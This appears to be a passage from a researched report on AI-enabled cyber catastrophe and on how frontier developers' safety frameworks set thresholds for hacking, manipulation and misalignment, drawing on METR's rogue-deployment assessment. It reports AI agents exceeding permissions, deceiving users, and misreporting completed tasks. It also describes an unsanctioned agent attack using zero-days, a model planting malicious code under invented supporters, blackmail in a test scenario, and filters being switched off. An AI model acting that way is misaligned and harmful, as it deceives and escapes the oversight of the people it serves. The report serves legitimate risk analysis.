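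Backups and manual work depend less on understanding the attack. An organisation with a clean copy of its data, kept where an intruder can't reach it, can rebuild without knowing exactly what happened. Staff who can work on paper can keep essential work going in the meantime. But an attacker who has been inside a network for months may have had time to corrupt the backups, and most organisations can do only part of their normal work on paper, for a limited time.

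### Between national harm and global catastrophe

Hacking has already caused national harm, at least as measured by cost. NotPetya and the attacks on Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover each cost more than $1 billion and disrupted many organisations besides the one the hackers entered. AI agents now have the skill for a large intrusion, so whether they could cause national harm depends mostly on whether they can get into a company that many others rely on and stay in its systems long enough to halt its operations.

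Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, estimated how often much larger events should occur. They took more than 150 events from insurance claims for 2020 to 2024, each with at least two victims, and found that the sizes plausibly follow a power law:

frequency of events of at least size *x* ∝ *x*^(−0.74)

An event ten times as large is then about 5.5 times as rare. An event costing $200 billion, 100 times the largest event of those years, should happen about once in 206 years. This estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years, and other curves that make extreme events rarer fit the data about equally well.

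The data also end before AI agents could carry out attacks, so the estimate covers only human hackers and accidents. A single AI attacking thousands of companies could make very large events much more common. A $200 billion loss still would not be a global catastrophe. Henderson and colleagues point out that two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more than that.

A catastrophe would require essential systems to fail in many countries at once and stay broken for longer than people could manage without them. Simultaneous failure matters because victims compete for the same help:

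days until the last victim recovers = (victims ÷ number that can rebuild at once) × days per rebuild

Suppose an attack wipes the networks of 1,000 companies the size of Maersk, there are enough specialists and spare computers for 50 to rebuild at a time, and each takes ten days. The last company would recover after 200 days. If those companies supplied electricity, fuel and food, many people could die long before then. The estimate is crude, since companies would improvise and governments would put the most important ones first. But rebuilding also requires power, telephones and clean copies of software, which the attack might have made unavailable too.

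Evidence supports parts of this scenario. NotPetya, a single program, disabled many large companies on the same day. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. In a 2007 test, American researchers wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it commands. Code can therefore break machines, which can't be restored from a backup. A large electrical transformer can take more than a year to replace.

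No attack has combined these effects on a large scale, so the evidence that hacking could cause a global catastrophe is weak. One obstacle has been that machines and settings differ from one power station or water works to the next. The people who attacked Ukraine's grid needed months to learn how three companies worked. AI agents could study thousands of sites at once, and Anthropic reports that AI already makes obscure systems easier for criminals to understand and exploit.

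An attacker would also have to stop people from going back to manual control. Ukraine's engineers could restore power in hours because their substations still had manual switches and the companies had enough staff to send out. Utilities that are more automated and have fewer staff who remember how to work manually would probably take longer.

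## Where companies, regulators and evaluators set the bar

AI companies try to decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, and they publish these as capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines a threshold as the point at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. It lists twelve companies with policies of this kind. The policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ a good deal in which remote means of harm they cover.

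### Hacking

OpenAI has the most specific hacking threshold of the three. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level, one above High, if, without human help, it can find zero-days, from minor to severe, in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can invent a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

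OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, describes how the company tests for such levels. OpenAI starts with automated tests that stand in for the real ability, and decides in advance which scores would be worrying. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not prove the model has it. OpenAI then adds evidence from human experts and outside evaluators before making an overall judgement. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

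It did this in August 2026 with Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

That rating is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face, in which Sol ran about one in twenty of the agents. Those agents found and used zero-days, and nobody had given them even the general goal of breaking in. The attack doesn't prove the rating wrong, because Hugging Face is one company, Sol's share of the work may have been small, and the hundreds of agents had far more computing power than a normal customer. But it suggests that a rating for one model is a poor guide to what a large group of agents can do.

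Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for hacking if it helps attackers enough with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with what they could do without generative AI. DeepMind runs early-warning tests in which it gives the model extra tools and computing power, and it sets an alert threshold that a model is meant to cross before it reaches the critical level. The framework does not record which Gemini models have reached these levels.

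Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) has no threshold for hacking. It covers only the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Another attack like NotPetya would fall well short of that, though it would cost about ten times the $1 billion threshold in California's law.

Anthropic does cover hacking in a separate framework for complying with the Californian law, which also has tiers for sabotage and loss of control. It also puts filters on its products. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards should block requests for ransomware and destructive sabotage, along with much legitimate security testing. Such filters don't work when a tester switches them off, as happened before Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project.

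### Persuasion

OpenAI tracked four risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023: persuasion, hacking, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion and cut the list to three: biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including its Model Spec (the public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

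The change followed from new criteria for what to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion probably fits the last criterion least well, since a campaign takes time and people can change their minds back. In the later experiments, much of the AI's effect on opinions had faded within months, which gives this reasoning some support. But voters can be unable to reverse an election result for years, even if they regret it a month later.

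The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", OpenAI's label for dangers that it studies but does not yet track. He had thought including persuasion was one of the best features of the first version, and that other companies should have copied it. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

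Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained instead that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. This matters for persuasion too, because extra training increased persuasiveness more than anything else in the large British experiments. A test of the original model could therefore miss much of what a fine-tuned version can do.

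Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical level for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. In the current version, a model reaches the level if its manipulative abilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through conversation, resulting in additional expected harm at a severe scale. The company tests for this with human participants, in studies like those of Akbulut and colleagues, and measures both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it does so (Google DeepMind, 2026).

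DeepMind calls the level exploratory and recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI dropped persuasion for what appears to be a similar reason, so the companies may disagree more about whether slow-developing harm needs a threshold than about the danger itself.

Experiments can measure only part of what DeepMind's wording requires. They can show how far an AI moves opinions, but DeepMind's framework doesn't define how large a change counts as substantial. Severe harm also depends on how many people the AI can reach and for how long, which evaluators can't learn from testing the model alone.

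European rules have since brought persuasion back into OpenAI's documents. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four risks: harmful manipulation, hacking (which it calls cyber offence), loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies set their own thresholds for each. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 includes manipulation, which it describes as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", and gives influence operations and election interference as examples.

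However, it sets no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing before it. That makes sense for a political campaign run through many customer accounts, because a laboratory test would not reveal the campaign. It is less convincing for an assistant that secretly steers its own users, because the assistant might speak to millions of voters before monitoring found the problem.

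Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has thresholds for harmful manipulation, hacking, advanced autonomy and loss of control. Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for harmful manipulation.

### Misalignment

Anthropic's main policy has a threshold for misaligned AI. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the AI could commit sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to AI used within AI companies, where it could influence how they train later models and judge those models' safety.

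No single test can show whether a model has reached this threshold. Anthropic instead publishes a written case every three to six months. The August *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that known misalignment is likely to do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

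Anthropic also rated the alignment risk as low when it released Mythos 5 in June, though it noted that general access to Fable 5 created new ways for harm to arise. In July, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's open-source project. This doesn't contradict the rating, which concerns global catastrophe, because the attack threatened only one project. For the same reason, a low rating offers little reassurance about harm on a national scale.

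DeepMind's nearest equivalent is a "tracked capability level", which it uses for significant harms that fall short of severe ones. A model reaches this level if it is good enough at understanding its own situation and getting round basic oversight that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". DeepMind then reviews the risk periodically, including from its own internal use of the model.

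OpenAI has three tiers for loss of control. It also calls these exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. A model in the top tier outperforms leading experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can gain resources "against active countermeasures". That is close to the persistence a remote-only AI would need to do serious harm. The Hugging Face agents lacked that persistence, since OpenAI could end their attack by switching them off.

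### Fraud, blackmail and recruitment

| Route | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic's main policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Critical level | High and Critical levels; three tiers | None, but tiers in a separate framework |
| Persuasion | Exploratory critical level | A risk category without tiers | None |
| Fraud | None | None, but theft counts as loss of control | None |
| Blackmail | None | None, but extortion counts as loss of control | None |
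| Recruitment | None | None | None |

OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes acts by an AI that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. Both this definition and the framework's figures for deaths and losses follow California's SB 53. But the framework's tiers measure general autonomy and deception, not how much money a model can steal or how often blackmail victims give in. A model could therefore become much better at fraud without moving up a tier.

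These gaps are partly reasonable. Fraud is an old crime that banks and police already fight. A company can't blackmail volunteers to test how well its model does it. Recruitment is usually lawful, and a model's ability to interview a shop assistant is not alarming in itself.

But the gaps also reflect how companies divide up the problem. DeepMind's thresholds for hacking and manipulation concern misuse, so they assume a human attacker, while its misalignment thresholds mostly concern an AI that undermines its developer. An AI that decided on its own to defraud strangers and pay helpers with the money would fit neither description well. OpenAI's definition of loss of control covers such an AI, but it comes with no way to measure how close a model is to becoming one.

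### METR's test for rogue deployments

METR asked a broader question than whether a model has a particular ability. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment. It divided the question as a detective might:

- **Means:** what harmful actions could the agents take?
- **Motive:** might they attempt them?
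- **Opportunity:** could an attempt succeed, given the company's safeguards?

The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it very robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

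According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent. They routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

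The agents misbehaved to complete their tasks, which is a rather different motive from the one in Karnofsky's argument. That motive gives an agent reason to steal a password but little reason to build a protected base and hold it for years. A sufficiently hard or badly specified task could still give an agent a reason to keep itself running.

Much of the evidence on motive comes from METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which catalogues 44 cases where agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its permissions and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its records, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if someone had used it.

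The catalogue is good evidence that such behaviour occurs, but not of how common it is or which company's models are worst. METR picked 18 of the cases from its own tests because they looked interesting. Another 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, a difference that probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how its models behave. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the cases are stronger evidence than the Summit Bridge blackmail, but METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept quiet.

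METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The Hugging Face attack came four months after the assessment and fits its main conclusion fairly well. OpenAI had started the agents but had not approved what they were doing together. They cooperated on a larger scale than "small" suggests, but they still couldn't survive a determined effort to shut them down.

The companies took part voluntarily, which limited what METR could publish. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and each could remove confidential details, but none could veto the final report. METR admits that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor important to its conclusions, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

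Anthropic had a veto over METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic removed nothing and that its comments did not change their conclusions. But they call the review relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They could assess whether the company's argument was sound, but could not independently check the facts behind it.

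METR had much better access for a second review, which covered the section on AI that automates research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Several abilities below the bar

Most thresholds rate one ability at a time, while a misaligned AI could use several. Mythos 5 did this when it invented supporters for its malicious code. Suppose that a company sets its bar at a 50% chance of getting into a well-defended network. An AI has a 20% chance by each of four routes: hacking in, deceiving an employee, blackmailing one, or paying one. It is well below the bar on every test. But if it can try all four, and the attempts are independent:

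chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁴ ≈ 59%

To keep the combined chance below 50%, the company would have to set the bar for each route at about 16%. It would then restrict some models that are good at one route but can't carry out the others.

The attempts would not be independent. A clumsy bribe would put the security staff on guard against phishing, and a company with strong technical defences probably trains its employees well too. Combining abilities can also make a plan more fragile. A large theft might require the AI to break into a bank, deceive the person who approves payments and launder the money. If it had a 50% chance at each step, the whole plan would work only one time in eight, and testing each ability separately would make the AI look more dangerous than it was.

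The misalignment thresholds already combine some abilities. Anthropic's covers access, autonomy and subterfuge, and DeepMind's covers stealth and situational awareness. None includes fraud, persuasion or recruitment, which an AI would use to get money and helpers outside the company.

Testing every combination of methods is impractical, because fraud, blackmail, persuasion, outrage campaigns, recruitment and hacking can combine in 57 ways, even if their order doesn't matter. A tester could instead give a model a goal in a simulated world and let it choose its methods. METR's assessment included eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. The results are harder to interpret, because a model may fail at one step that its successor will manage easily, and a simulated employee may be easier to fool than a real one.

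This is a good reason to keep single-ability thresholds as well. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so different testers can repeat the test and compare models over time. A company can also use a result for one ability to decide which safeguard to strengthen. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, it paused any work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The threshold was only partly responsible for these delays, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also concluded that it needed a broader approach than its current framework.

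Even a single ability can be hard to measure near the threshold. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. By August, its best tests of research tasks had become too easy to show differences between models.

Enforcement is weaker still, because the companies mostly write the thresholds, run the tests and judge the results themselves. DeepMind's policy allows it to release a model that has reached a critical level partly on the grounds that rival models are just as capable and have few safeguards. Anthropic recommends some protections for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt them on its own. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on DeepMind's policy, criticises it for relying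 on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law require developers to test for catastrophic risks, including hacking and loss of control, and answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results. The agency could fairly easily order a company to show whether its model can write working exploits. An order to show what the model could achieve by combining exploits with bribes and false identities would be much harder to write, and a company that disliked the result could dispute every assumption in the test.
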